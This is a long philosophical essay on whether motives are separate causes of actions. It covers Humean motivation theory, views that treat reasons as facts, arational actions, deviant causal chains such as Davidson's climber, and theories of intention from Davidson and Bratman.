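If a motive is a separate cause of an action, it has to be something in the agent. Larry's desire for a haircut could move his legs because he already had it when he set off for the barber's. But people seldom mention their states of mind when they give their reasons. If a neighbour asks a woman why she is running out of her house, she will answer that it is on fire, which is a fact about the house. If that fact is her reason, her reason is not a state of mind, and we need to know how it relates to the states that do move her legs.

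### The Humean theory of motivation

The argument for placing the motive in the agent goes back to Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. He thought that being angry is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that truth is agreement with the relations of ideas or with matters of fact. Passions and actions cannot agree or disagree with anything in this way, so reason cannot show that they are false. He concluded that reason by itself neither produces nor prevents an action. A thirsty man can use reason to work out where the well is, but he walks there because he wants to drink.

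Modern Humeans accept that a desire is about something, as a desire for coffee is about coffee, but they keep Hume's conclusion. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the best-known defence of their view. According to the theory, anyone who acts for a reason must have a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action is a way to get it, a pair like Davidson's primary reason. Smith calls this pair a motivating reason, though many philosophers now use that phrase for the consideration in light of which the agent acted, such as the fire.

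The Humean theory of motivation is about what moves people, not what they ought to do. Lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a man standing on a woman's foot. He has a reason to get off, but he stays because he wants to hurt her and believes that he is hurting her. The theory covers only his desire and belief, so a Humean can accept that he ought to get off regardless of what he wants.

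Smith's argument relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is true only if it matches the world, whereas someone satisfies a desire by making the world match it. Suppose a man believes that his kitchen window is shut and also wants it to be shut. If he finds it open, he loses the belief but keeps the desire, and he shuts the window. Smith defined the two kinds of state by tendencies of this sort and argued as follows:

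1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to match, not one that has to match the world.
3. To be in such a state is to have a desire.
4. Therefore, anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The definition by tendencies is probably too simple. A father may go on believing that his son is innocent after seeing the evidence against him, and a woman may want her team to have won yesterday although nothing she does could bring that about. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that we should understand the difference between belief and desire in normative terms. On such an account, the father's state is a belief because it is mistaken if his son is guilty, whether or not he gives it up.

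Other critics deny that beliefs and desires are always separate states. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* mentions "besire" theorists, who think that one state can function as both. Someone's conviction that she must help an injured stranger might both describe the situation and move her to help. Humeans reply that depressed people can keep such a conviction but lose all inclination to act on it, which suggests that two states were involved.

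In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit objected that Smith had missed the central issue and that his arguments would not settle it. Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason, not where the desire came from or whether it contributed anything.

### Desires that follow from reasons

Thomas Nagel had already used this gap in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us. We have others, which Nagel called motivated desires, because we see a reason for something. A man who finds nothing to eat at home, for example, comes to want to go shopping. Nagel agreed that anyone who acts for a reason has a suitable desire, but he thought that in many cases this merely follows from the fact that the reason moved the person, so the desire is not one of the things that moved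 them.

Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose a woman who will spend next winter in Italy starts learning Italian now. She wants to learn it because she sees that she will have a reason to speak it. On Nagel's view, to say that she wants to learn is only to say that this reason moved her.

A Humean will look for an earlier desire. The man wants to go shopping because he is hungry, and the woman may have a standing desire for her own future welfare. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* argues that Humeans who trace every motivated desire back this way have to posit some morbid and unlikely desires.

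It is also unclear how a desire spreads from an end to the means. If the hungry man knows that the only food is in the shop and still feels no inclination to go there, we will think him irrational. But if he needed a further desire to take the means to his ends before he could want to go, he would seem to need another desire to apply that one, and so on without end. At some point, thinking must be able to produce a new desire without the help of a further one. Humeans can accept this, because the man was already hungry and they deny only that thinking can produce a desire where there was none. Prudence doesn't clearly refute them, since it is hard to distinguish a standing concern for one's future from a readiness to recognise reasons that lie in the future.

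Nagel and the Humeans still agree that something in the agent moves her, whether a desire or the recognition of a reason. Philosophers who think that reasons are facts disagree with both.

### Acting on the fire

Jonathan Dancy, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman all deny that the reasons for which we act are states of mind. On their view, if a woman runs because her house is on fire, her reason is that the house is on fire, not her belief that it is. As she decides what to do, she thinks about the flames and the stairs, not her own beliefs. The opposing view, called psychologism, used to be dominant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes it as a minority view.

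Dancy starts from the idea that people can act for good reasons. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce obesity in children, that is a good reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and it can also be her reason for introducing it. If her reason had to be a state of mind, it could never be the good reason, because a state of mind is not a fact about the tax.

A defender of psychologism might answer that the minister's reason is a fact, namely the fact that she believes the tax will reduce obesity. But people rarely act on facts about their own beliefs, and they act differently when they do. In an example of Hyman's, a man goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him. He is acting on the fact that he has this conviction, presumably because he suspects that he is ill. If he were acting on the supposed fact that he is being pursued, he would be more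 likely to hide. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, adds that if our beliefs themselves counted in favour of acting, making them more accurate would not teach us more about what we have reason to do.

Psychologism draws some support from the fact that people can't act for reasons they are unaware of. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, accepts this but thinks philosophers are wrong to conclude from it that reasons are states of mind. In her example, she waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. She must be aware of this fact to act on it, but her reason is the fact, not her awareness of it.

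Hyman holds that a fact can guide someone only if she knows it. If she bets heavily on Pegasus to win the Grand National because of a hunch, and Pegasus wins, she is merely lucky and was not guided by the fact that Pegasus would win. Dustin Locke disagrees. He imagines a driver in a district full of fake barns who happens to see the only real one. Many philosophers deny that this driver knows it is a barn, but Locke thinks the driver could still be guided by the fact that it is a barn when he drives towards it.

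### When there is no fire

Suppose the woman smelt a neighbour's bonfire and her house was never on fire. She did not run on a whim, so she seems to have had a reason. But a fire in her house can't explain why she ran, because there wasn't one. Hieronymi gives the example of Erin, who leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks a meeting is over. Similarly, Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place.

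Defenders of psychologism can explain these cases easily. On their view, the woman's reason was her belief, which she had whether or not there was a fire. Her belief also seems to be her reason when the fire is real. If the belief is enough to explain why she ran from an imaginary fire, a real one seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Dancy instead holds that her reason was that the house was on fire, and that this explains her running even though it is false. He accepts that this means giving up the principle that only what is the case can explain anything. Hieronymi thinks this gives up too much. Peter Unger thought it was inconsistent even to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't going to close. His objection also applies to philosophers who identify reasons with propositions, true or false, whether or not they think a false proposition can explain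 anything.

Alvarez holds that the woman had only an apparent reason, something false that she treated as a reason. On this view, the fact that she believed the house was on fire explains why she ran. This seems the best of the replies, because every explanation it offers is true, and when there is a fire, the fire is still her reason. Oddly, it implies that a woman who runs from a real fire acts for a reason, while one who runs in the same way from an imaginary fire acts only for an apparent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement is partly just about words, but that there is a real question about what is essential to reasons. A false proposition can be a reason if a reason is whatever can serve as a premise in reasoning, but not if reasons have to explain things or settle what we ought to do.

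The case of error also doesn't show that a real fire is irrelevant. A woman who has only smelt a bonfire will probably look back, see no smoke and go in again. If the house is burning, she will see the flames and keep running. The fire therefore helps to explain her behaviour over several minutes, though a causalist can add that it does so by giving her further beliefs. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, points out that on the usual causal view, the facts that justify an action have no further role once the agent has the appropriate state of mind.

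### Causal explanations and mental causes

Explanations by reasons might be causal even if reasons are facts. Alvarez points out that causalists usually combine two claims, that explanations by reasons are causal and that the reason is a mental state or event that causes the action. Someone could accept that "She ran because the house was on fire" is a causal explanation without thinking that it names a cause inside her. It might be causal because it implies that she would have stayed if the house had not been on fire, and because generalizations about how people behave support this. Philosophers who take this position think that Davidson's challenge supports at most the claim that explanations by reasons are causal.

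Alvarez argues against the claim that reasons are mental causes. When there is no fire, we might explain the woman's running by "her believing that the house was on fire". In an explanation, we can always replace that phrase with "the fact that she believed that the house was on fire", even though it looks like the name of a state inside her. Alvarez borrows a comparison from P. F. Strawson, who discussed the statement that a man's death's coming when it did was responsible for the breakdown of negotiations. The man's death happened at a certain time, but its coming when it did is a fact, and facts don't happen at times. Similarly, the woman's believing that the house was on fire is a fact about her, just as it may be a fact about someone that he is rich or diabetic.

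A causalist can reply that if the woman believed the house was on fire, she was in a state of believing it, and this state caused her to run. Alvarez points out that this gives up the claim that reasons themselves are causes. She also doubts that it would connect reasons with brain science in the way many causalists hope. "Movement" can mean either that someone moves her legs or that her legs move. Brain events cause her legs to move, but her action is moving them, which means causing that motion. It seems absurd to identify causing an event with the event caused, so Alvarez concludes that the brain events do not cause the action.

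A causalist can accept that the belief is not a reason and still hold that the motive is a separate cause, as long as the belief is distinct from the running and helps to cause it. The argument about motion is a more serious problem for Davidson, who thought that raising an arm and the arm's rising were the same event. Other causalists, following John Stuart Mill, take an action to consist of a state of mind and the motion it causes. The argument doesn't apply to them, but on their view the state of mind is part of the action.

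### Settling the question whether to act

Hieronymi accepts Davidson's demand that an explanation of an action cite truths and show why the person actually acted. But she shares a worry Nagel raised in 1986. If beliefs and desires cause what we do, and it makes no difference whether we treat anything as a good reason, then it seems we never really act for reasons.

Most philosophers describe a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Hieronymi describes it as a consideration that bears on a question. Erin's question is whether to leave the room, and the meeting's being over bears on it. Someone watching Erin has a different question, namely why she left. Hieronymi answers that Erin took the meeting's being over to settle whether to leave, thereby came to intend to leave, and carried out that intention. This explanation can be true even if the meeting was not over, because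 it is still a fact that Erin took the meeting's being over to settle her question.

Taking something to settle a question, in this sense, means treating it as conclusive, with or without believing that it is. People also need not ask themselves the question. This matters because, as Dancy (2021) points out in *Response to Schwenkler*, someone can act for a reason without doing anything worth calling reasoning. For example, a woman in a burning house runs without stopping to consider whether she should.

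Hieronymi admits that her explanation may sound empty. She compares it with saying that someone won a match because she earned more points than her opponent. Nobody learns much from this, but any fuller explanation has to include how she earned those points, or it will only explain how her racquet kept hitting the ball. Similarly, an account of Erin's nerves and muscles unconnected to her settling the question might explain how her body came to be in the corridor, but it would not explain why she left.

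Hieronymi deliberately keeps the account neutral about causation, so it seems to postpone Davidson's challenge instead of answering it. If Erin was also bored, we still need to know what makes it true that she took the fact that the meeting was over, and not her boredom, to settle the question.

### Kicking the door

The woman and Erin both see some point in what they do. In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people sometimes act intentionally without seeing any point in it. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) lists her examples, including kicking a door out of anger, jumping up and down for joy, gouging holes in someone's picture out of hatred, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* gives Hursthouse's three conditions for such actions: the agent acts intentionally, does not act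 for a reason, and would not have acted if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

The widower has a desire to roll around in the clothes, but according to Hursthouse he has no belief that doing so is a means to anything. She rejected two explanations a Humean might offer, that he wants to express his grief or that he hopes to get some pleasure from it. Scarantino and Nielsen agree, because people often do such things without a separate desire to express an emotion or any expectation of pleasure.

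Smith replied that the widower does have a suitable belief, since he wants to roll around in the clothes and believes that he can do so just by doing what he is doing. Smith conceded that this tells us very little, because we want to know why anyone would have such a desire. He added that grief disposes people to think, want and do all sorts of things. Kovach and De Lancey objected that if grief disposes people to do these things, then grief already explains what the widower does, and the belief and the desire are superfluous.

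A Humean can answer that grief also makes people tremble, and trembling is not an action. In *Humeanism, Psychologism, and the Normative Story*, Smith (2009) holds that an event is an action only if a desire and a belief explain it. Grief could then explain why the widower has his desire, while the desire and belief make what he does an action. This defends the theory, but the belief that he can roll around by rolling around looks like something Humeans added only because their theory requires it.

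Peter Goldie tried to make the desires themselves more intelligible. If Jane hates Joan, we can understand why she might want to scratch out Joan's eyes. She is too civilized to do it, so she imagines doing it and attacks Joan's picture instead. But Jane could have imagined it and left the picture alone, and the man who kicks a door need not be imagining that it is anyone. Scarantino and Nielsen think there is more than one kind of arational action. In some, the agent is pursuing the emotion's own goal. Others resemble what animals do when something thwarts their motivations or when those motivations conflict.

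Even when an emotional action has a purpose, the purpose may not be what moves the agent. In *Moral Interiority*, Piper gives the example of a driver who honks the horn intentionally but is moved to do so by frustration at a traffic jam.

These cases are no easier for philosophers who hold that reasons are facts. The widower has a reason to grieve, since his wife has died, but her death doesn't seem to count in favour of rolling around in her clothes, and he need not think it does. It seems better to say that he has a motive, his grief, but no reason for doing this. Singh suggests in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that, on Anscombe's view, actions done for no particular reason are still in some sense intelligible. So even if all reasons are facts, some motives are states of the agent.

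### Whether the motive and the action could exist apart

On the Humean theory, the woman could have frozen on the stairs with the same belief about the fire and the same desire to live. If Smith is right about what makes an event an action, she would not have acted if she had sleepwalked outside. An action therefore requires some belief and desire, though the theory leaves open whether the same action could have had different ones. On Nagel's view, she could have recognised her reason to leave and still stayed. But if her desire to leave merely follows from the fact that the reason moved her, the desire is not a separate thing that could have moved her in place of the reason.

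If a woman runs because a house is on fire, and her reason is the fire itself, the reason is easy to separate from the action, because the house could have burned without her running. Her acting on the fire is much harder to separate from her running, since she acts on it by running. Someone who holds that reasons are facts can therefore accept that the reason and the action are two things but deny that her being moved by the reason is a third.

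On Hieronymi's account, Erin could have settled the question of whether to leave and then found the door locked, but she could not have left for a reason without settling that question. Hieronymi leaves open whether settling the question and leaving are two causally connected events.

The widower would still have grieved if he had given the clothes away. He might also have made the same movements years later without the grief, perhaps to amuse his grandchildren, but few people would say he was doing the same thing.

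## The causal path from motive to movement

Causalism suggests a definition on which a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if suitable mental states cause it. For Davidson, the suitable states were a primary reason, while many later causalists use an intention instead. The definition includes Larry's walk to the barber and excludes the jerk of a tickled sleeper's arm. If the definition were correct, Wittgenstein's subtraction of the movement from the action would leave a state of mind that caused the movement.

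### The climber and the wild pigs

In 1973, Davidson himself described a case that the definition gets wrong. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They give him a reason to loosen his hold and cause him to loosen it, but he never chooses to and does not do it intentionally.

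Philosophers call the route from the climber's desire to his movement a deviant causal chain. Brewer points out that the release depends causally on the climber's reasons, yet it would be misleading to say that he dropped his partner because he was fed up with holding the partner's weight. The example also weakens Davidson's answer to his own challenge. Davidson had argued that Larry went to the barber for a haircut, not for cream soda, because the desire for a haircut caused him to go. But the climber's desire caused his hand to open without being his reason for opening it.

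Adding another mental state doesn't help. Davidson noted that even if the belief and desire first caused the climber to want to loosen his hold, we would still have to ask how this new want caused the movement, since it could unnerve him too. Intentions have the same problem. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) repeats Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over.

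In other cases the agent does act, but the result comes about in the wrong way. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the climber's case primary deviance and the stampede secondary deviance. *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005) retells an example from Roderick Chisholm that has features of both. A man wants to kill his uncle for an inheritance. While he is driving, the desire agitates him so badly that he loses control of the car and runs someone over. The victim happens to be his uncle.

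Causalists usually respond that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way". They then have to say which way that is.

### Nothing in between

Mele suggested in 1992 that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with no other cause in between. This condition excludes the case of the philosopher and the glass, because his intention upsets him and being upset makes his hand shake. It also excludes the case of Davidson's climber, who never forms an intention.

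But something always comes between an intention and a movement. When a woman raises her arm, signals travel along her nerves and her muscles contract before the arm goes up. A defender of the proposal can say that her action includes the signals and so begins in her brain, but he then needs a reason not to count the philosopher's agitation as part of the philosopher's action too. The natural reason is that the signals are part of how she raises her arm, while the agitation is not part of how the philosopher does anything. But this reason relies on the idea of doing something, which the definition was meant to explain.

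The proposal doesn't help with the pig example either. We can't require that nothing come between the killer's intention and the death, because even an ordinary shooting involves a trigger, a bullet and a wound.

### Sensitivity to the agent's aims

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith require the movement to be sensitive to changes in the situation or in the agent's mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson's climber would not have released the rope differently if it had been stickier, or behaved differently if he had realized that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. Bishop's version requires that, over a wide enough range of intentions, the behaviour would have matched whatever the agent intended. The pigs seem to fail this test too, since they would have trampled the victim even if the man had been trying only to wound him.

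It is hard to say how much sensitivity to require. Peacocke's version requires a different behaviour for each possible intention. Erasmus Mayr, whose objections Shepherd discusses, replies with the example of a baseball pitcher who intends to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. His control may be so coarse that his arm would have moved at the same speed if he had aimed at 69 or 71, but he still acts intentionally.

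A looser match between intentions and behaviour allows for the pitcher, but Mayr thinks it fails for abilities that are simply on or off. One man can wiggle his ears but can't vary how he does it. Another man can't wiggle his ears, but he intends to, and by a fluke his intention makes them wiggle. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and neither man's movements depend on his intention in any further way. Shepherd answers that we should look at more occasions, since the first man can wiggle his ears again tomorrow and the second presumably can't.

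Shepherd also doubts that an agent needs to be sensitive to other possible intentions to be in control. Someone might be able to carry out her plan in many different conditions, yet be unable to carry out any slight variation on it. She would have trouble if she changed her mind, but she seems to be in control while she keeps to the plan.

Markus Schlosser suggests that an intention must cause a movement in virtue of its content, or what it is an intention to do. This addresses the worry that Davidson's theory gives the content of Larry's desire no part in moving his legs. Schlosser holds that the climber's nervousness has no content, so whatever it causes cannot be a response to the content of his intention. Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that when someone kicks a ball, many small movements of her leg just happen and are not responses to what she wants. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and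 Guidance*, points out that a causalist can reply that she kicks the ball intentionally but does not intentionally lift her leg by twelve centimetres.

Di Nucci objects that Schlosser only stipulates that nervousness breaks the link with content. This seems right. The climber is nervous because his thought is about dropping a man. If he had been thinking about lunch, his hand would have stayed closed, so the content of the thought helps to explain why his hand opened.

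### Guidance during the movement

All these proposals distinguish actions from other movements by what led up to the movement or by how the movement depends on what came before. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that we should ask instead whether the person is guiding the movement as it happens.

For Frankfurt, an action is purposive behaviour that the agent guides. Behaviour is purposive when a mechanism would adjust its course if something interfered. Carafa gives Frankfurt's example of a pupil that dilates when the light fades. The dilation is purposive, but it isn't an action, because the person doesn't guide it.

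An agent can guide a movement without ever correcting it. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with his car's speed and direction, so he does nothing. He is still guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively. The climber can no longer intervene in this way once his nerves have loosened his hand, so he is not guiding its movement.

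Frankfurt did not think that guidance depends on what caused the movement, but some causalists have adopted the idea of guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kieran Setiya, who holds that in a basic case of intentional action, a desire causes the behaviour and then continues to guide it towards the object of the desire.

On the simple formula, a motive could start an action and then no longer be needed, like the spark that lights a fire. If the motive guides the movement, it is more like the fire's fuel. Suppose the man at the pump wants to poison the household but stops wanting to halfway through. He may stop pumping, or he may continue for some other reason. Either way, his original motive guides no further pumping. We therefore can't separate the motive from the action just by saying that the motive comes first. They could still be distinct, as fuel and fire are, even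 though a fire goes out without fuel.

The coasting driver complicates this picture. While the car runs straight, his wish to get home makes no difference to its path. If he stopped caring where it went, it might roll down the same stretch of road in exactly the same way, but he would no longer be guiding it. The difference is in how he would respond if the car began to drift. So a motive can matter to whether someone is acting at a given moment without affecting the movement at that moment.

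Guidance has difficulties of its own. If fear kept the climber's hand open against his every effort to close it, the fear would also be correcting the movement, but he would not be guiding it. We therefore have to explain what makes some corrections the agent's own. If they are his because his intentions produce them, we have to specify how the intentions must do so, and deviant chains could appear again. Di Nucci, who revives Frankfurt's view as a rival to causalism, denies that we have to explain guidance by psychological states that cause the movement. He suggests that guidance might consist in abilities or dispositions to intervene, but doesn't develop this into a full account.

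Di Nucci thinks that the man with the gun did not kill intentionally because he could not control the pigs. But no one can steer a bullet after firing it, and people do kill intentionally with guns. Someone might also fire in order to stampede the pigs. Di Nucci replies that a person who expects to fail does not intend to succeed, just as a first-time golfer who hits a hole in one has not done so intentionally. This reply works for a wild gamble, but a farmer who knows that his pigs always bolt down the same lane has good reason to expect success. He seems to kill his victim intentionally, even though he cannot control the pigs once they are running.

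### Following the plan

Unlike Davidson's gunman, the farmer planned on the pigs. In 1994, Mele and Paul Moser defined intentional action as requiring the agent to follow a plan. The process must also be close to what her evidence led her to expect, unless she succeeds through a reliable skill. Her route must also be a reliable means to the result. The gunman's plan involved a bullet but no pigs, so he did not kill intentionally.

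Di Nucci objects that this changes the example. The gunman intended to kill his victim, but under the definition he intends to do it with a bullet in the chest. Even then, the bullet might hit the victim's vest and knock him onto a knife. Excluding that case would require a more detailed plan, and excluding further cases would eventually require more detail than anyone's plans really have. The first part of this objection is not very convincing, because someone who aims a gun at a person normally does expect the bullet to do the killing. He would be surprised if a knife or pigs killed the victim instead, even if he had never thought of either.

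Another of Di Nucci's cases is harder to answer. Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet goes exactly where he planned, but only because an invisible superhero guides it there from halfway. Everything Ian planned has happened, yet it seems that he did not kill Jen. The example is also a problem for sensitivity if the superhero would have taken the bullet wherever Ian wanted it to go.

Mele and Moser could reply that their definition requires the reliability of Ian's method to depend on his own control over whether he succeeds. Di Nucci would take this as a concession, since he thinks control is what all these cases lack. The definition also uses the word "suitably" five times and would be hard to apply without already knowing which actions are intentional.

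Plans are even less help in explaining the climber's case because, as Bishop pointed out, loosening a hand is so simple that people rarely have a plan for how to do it. Mele and Moser's definition also requires that the agent's behaviour be an action, so it assumes the distinction between acting and merely moving that the climber's case calls into question.

### Attention, motor control and reliable routes

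Some recent philosophers use the psychology of movement control to explain what it is for a motive to cause a movement in the right way. Wayne Wu starts from what he calls the many-many problem. At any moment, an agent faces many things she could act on and many ways of responding to them. A creature that could respond to a stimulus in only one way would be showing a reflex, not acting. According to Wu, an agent's intention solves the problem by directing her attention, so that one target is linked to one response. The climber's hand opens from nervousness, without an intention directing his attention to select that movement.

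Shepherd doubts that this is the whole answer, because attention can go wrong too. Wu requires the intention to produce an "appropriate" link between target and response. If some of the links that attention produces are deviant, we still need to know which ones are appropriate. If all of them are appropriate, the account is mistaken, because an intention might fluster someone so much that her attention lands on the right target by accident.

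Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie distinguish intentions for later, intentions for now, and finer-grained motor intentions, which govern the details of a movement. They argue that deviant cases go wrong at the motor level. The philosopher with the glass intends to knock it over now, but no motor intention guides his hand towards it. This seems to describe well what goes wrong in human beings, but it may not define intentional action, because an animal or an alien with a very different control system might also act intentionally. A motor intention might also conceivably produce its movement through a freak chain of causes.

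Shepherd therefore gives an account that doesn't mention any particular mechanism. Suppose that an agent with a plan behaves in a way that fulfils it to some degree. According to Shepherd, the plan causes the behaviour non-deviantly if and only if:

1. the agent does about as well as she normally does in circumstances of this kind;
2. the causal route that her behaviour took leads to that degree of success often enough in such circumstances;
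3. the plan is one of the causes of her behaviour.

A hand that shakes uncontrollably will usually miss the glass, and a gunshot that misses by a mile will hardly ever kill anyone by stampeding wild pigs that trample them. Shepherd adds an example from his last high-school basketball game. A nervous opponent jumped with his back to the basket and flipped the ball up, and a strange spin carried it in. Shepherd thinks the causal path was deviant both between the intention and the flip and between the flip and the basket.

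Whether a success counts as normal depends on which circumstances are of the same kind. Suppose a man is both anxious and well rested. His success is unusual among occasions when he is anxious but normal among occasions when he is well rested. Shepherd holds fixed every causally relevant feature of the actual occasion, including both the man's anxiety and his being well rested.

The climber raises the problem again if he intends to let go, and his hands are so tired and his nerves so weak that forming this intention almost always makes him lose his grip. If we hold the tiredness and the nerves fixed, the route through his nerves is reliable. Shepherd considers such a climber and replies that if the climber planned to let go in a particular way, his behaviour may not match his plan. But he might plan only to let go. Shepherd also describes an angel balanced on the head of a pin that intends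 to fall and will fall however it moves. He accepts that whatever the angel does is non-deviantly caused. This is harder to accept about the climber, because even if he always loses his nerve, losing it does not seem to be a way of letting go.

### Whether anyone can define "the right way"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Anscombe, Levy and Horst among philosophers who doubt that the problem has a solution. The sceptical argument is that no one can explain what "in the right way" means without already using the idea of intentional action. If so, the definition is circular.

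The history of the repairs gives the sceptics some support. Nerve signals belong to the right route because they are part of how the woman raises her arm. Frankfurt's corrections have to be the agent's own, and Wu's links have to be appropriate. Timothy Williamson, whom Shepherd quotes, compares the attempts to the epicycles that astronomers added to save a failing theory. But a long run of failures does not prove that a definition is impossible, and Shepherd's conditions at least do not openly assume what they should explain.

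Davidson shared the sceptics' doubts about a definition. In 1963 he had believed that someone could describe the right way without circularity, but ten years later he despaired of it. He thought if we could list every condition that separates the climber from someone who lets go on purpose, we would have a law of when people act intentionally, and he had separate reasons for thinking there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires. He nevertheless remained a causalist. The climber shows only that a suitable cause is not enough for an intentional action, and every intentional action might still need one. Davidson could also still claim that an action involves only beliefs, desires, movements and the relations between them, with no mysterious act of will.

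Shepherd takes a similar view. He says that a causalist has to hold only that causation is necessary for intentional action, and that it would be strange if an agent could do something intentionally when neither she nor any process in her caused it. Douglas Lavin thinks that causalists must also build actions out of mere movements, which involve no purpose until a state of mind is added as their cause. He thinks they therefore have to start from basic actions, which people perform without doing anything else as a means, and he argues that there are none. Shepherd replies that a causalist does not need such building blocks. She can use the idea of intention freely in describing what people do, as psychologists do, and leave it to others to explain how intentions fit into the physical world.

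In *On deviant causal chains*, Tännsjö goes further and argues that causalists do not need a general criterion of deviance. We can usually tell that something has gone wrong in a particular case, as with the climber, without a rule that covers every case.

Causalists can also point out that deviance occurs outside action too. Shepherd reports Ernest Sosa's example of a fragile glass that is about to smash on the floor when a ray strong enough to shatter an iron dumbbell breaks it. The glass was disposed to break, and it broke, but its breaking was not a manifestation of its fragility. It is hard to say in general terms what was missing, yet no one concludes that fragility has nothing to do with why glasses break. John Hyman blames the problem on Hume's theory of causation, and thinks it disappears once we accept that things have real powers and dispositions. Some philosophers also argue that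 non-causal accounts of action face a parallel problem.

These replies keep the claim that motives cause actions, but they give up the simple answer to Wittgenstein. If we need the idea of intentional action to pick out the right causal routes, we can't explain what an action is by starting with a movement and adding a motive as its cause. It doesn't follow that the motive is part of the action, just as a foot isn't part of the footprint it causes.

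## Intention between motive and action

Davidson's climber never decided to let go of the rope, but Davidson's 1963 account of action did not treat such a decision as a separate state. He thought the phrase "the intention with which he did it" meant only that a suitable desire and belief had caused the action, and did not name a state of mind. Davidson later changed his mind. If an intention is a further state between the motive and the movement, we can ask both whether a motive can be separated from the intention it leads to and whether the intention can be separated from what the agent does.

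### The squirrel house

Davidson changed his mind because of cases in which someone intends to do something, such as build a squirrel house, without having deliberated about it or ever acting on it. He called this pure intending. His earlier account explained intentions by how desires and beliefs cause actions, but pure intending involves no action.

Davidson thought that something like pure intending also occurs in ordinary action. While someone writes the "a" in "action", he intends to write the remaining letters. This attitude seems no different from the one he had just before he started. So any action that takes much time seems to involve something like pure intending.

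Davidson argues that an intention is not a promise or a command to oneself. Someone who breaks a promise owes an explanation, but a man who changes his mind about building a squirrel house doesn't owe himself one. Davidson also denies that an intention is a belief about what one will do. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Luca Ferrero, in a chapter on Davidson's theory of intention, reports that Davidson's strongest argument for separating intention from belief was that they require different kinds of reasons. The man must see something good about building a squirrel house to intend to build it, but he needs evidence about himself, such as whether he usually finishes his projects, to predict that he will.

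Desires are more like intentions, but a desire presents an action as good only in some respect. Davidson had already needed something stronger in 1969 to explain weakness of will, in which people intentionally act against their own better judgement. Suppose a man can spend the evening on his tax return or on a film. In Davidson's account, he reasons in three stages:

1. The tax return is desirable because it will save him a fine, and the film is desirable because it will be fun.
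2. All things considered, the tax return is more desirable.
3. He should do the tax return, with no further qualification.

Only the last judgment, which Davidson called "all-out", leads to action. A weak-willed man accepts the first two but then makes an all-out judgment in favour of the film, simply because it will be fun. Davidson later identified intentions with all-out judgments. On this account, desires and beliefs still help to cause actions, but by leading to such a judgment.

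Ferrero points out that the man could also fail later. He might decide at six o'clock to do the tax return, realize at eight that it is time to start, and watch the film anyway. Davidson's account of weakness of will does not cover this case, because it puts the failure before the all-out judgment.

### Two equally good holidays

Michael Bratman, who developed the planning theory of agency, had a further objection to Davidson's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who can take one holiday a year and has narrowed the choice to Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach. She is convinced that they are equally desirable, but well before the holiday she forms an intention to go to Daytona Beach.

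It is hard to find an all-out judgment that matches her intention to go to Daytona Beach. She hasn't judged that Daytona Beach is better, since she still thinks it and Poughkeepsie are equally good. She can judge that Daytona Beach is good enough to go to, but she can say the same of Poughkeepsie, and she doesn't intend to go there.

Suppose a woman has equally strong motives for taking a holiday in Daytona Beach and in Poughkeepsie. Her motives may still be equal after she chooses Daytona Beach, even though she now intends to go there. She could therefore have had the same motives and intended to go to Poughkeepsie. Her wish for a rest explains why she is taking a holiday, but not why she is going to Daytona Beach instead of Poughkeepsie. A causalist can say that something must have caused her to choose Daytona Beach, perhaps the order in which she looked at the brochures, but that would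 be a cause of her choice and not her motive for it.

Someone who thinks that intentions are just desires and beliefs might reply that, by choosing Daytona Beach, she came to want it more. This doesn't seem to be enough. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both, but that it would be irrational for him to intend both.

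Bratman explains this difference by what intentions are for. People have limited time to deliberate, and an intention settles a question so that the agent can stop thinking about it. It also helps her coordinate her later plans. Once the woman intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can decide how long to stay and book a hotel there. The booking will be useless if she keeps changing her mind, so intentions have to be fairly stable. They also have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, meaning that she could carry out all her plans if those beliefs were true.

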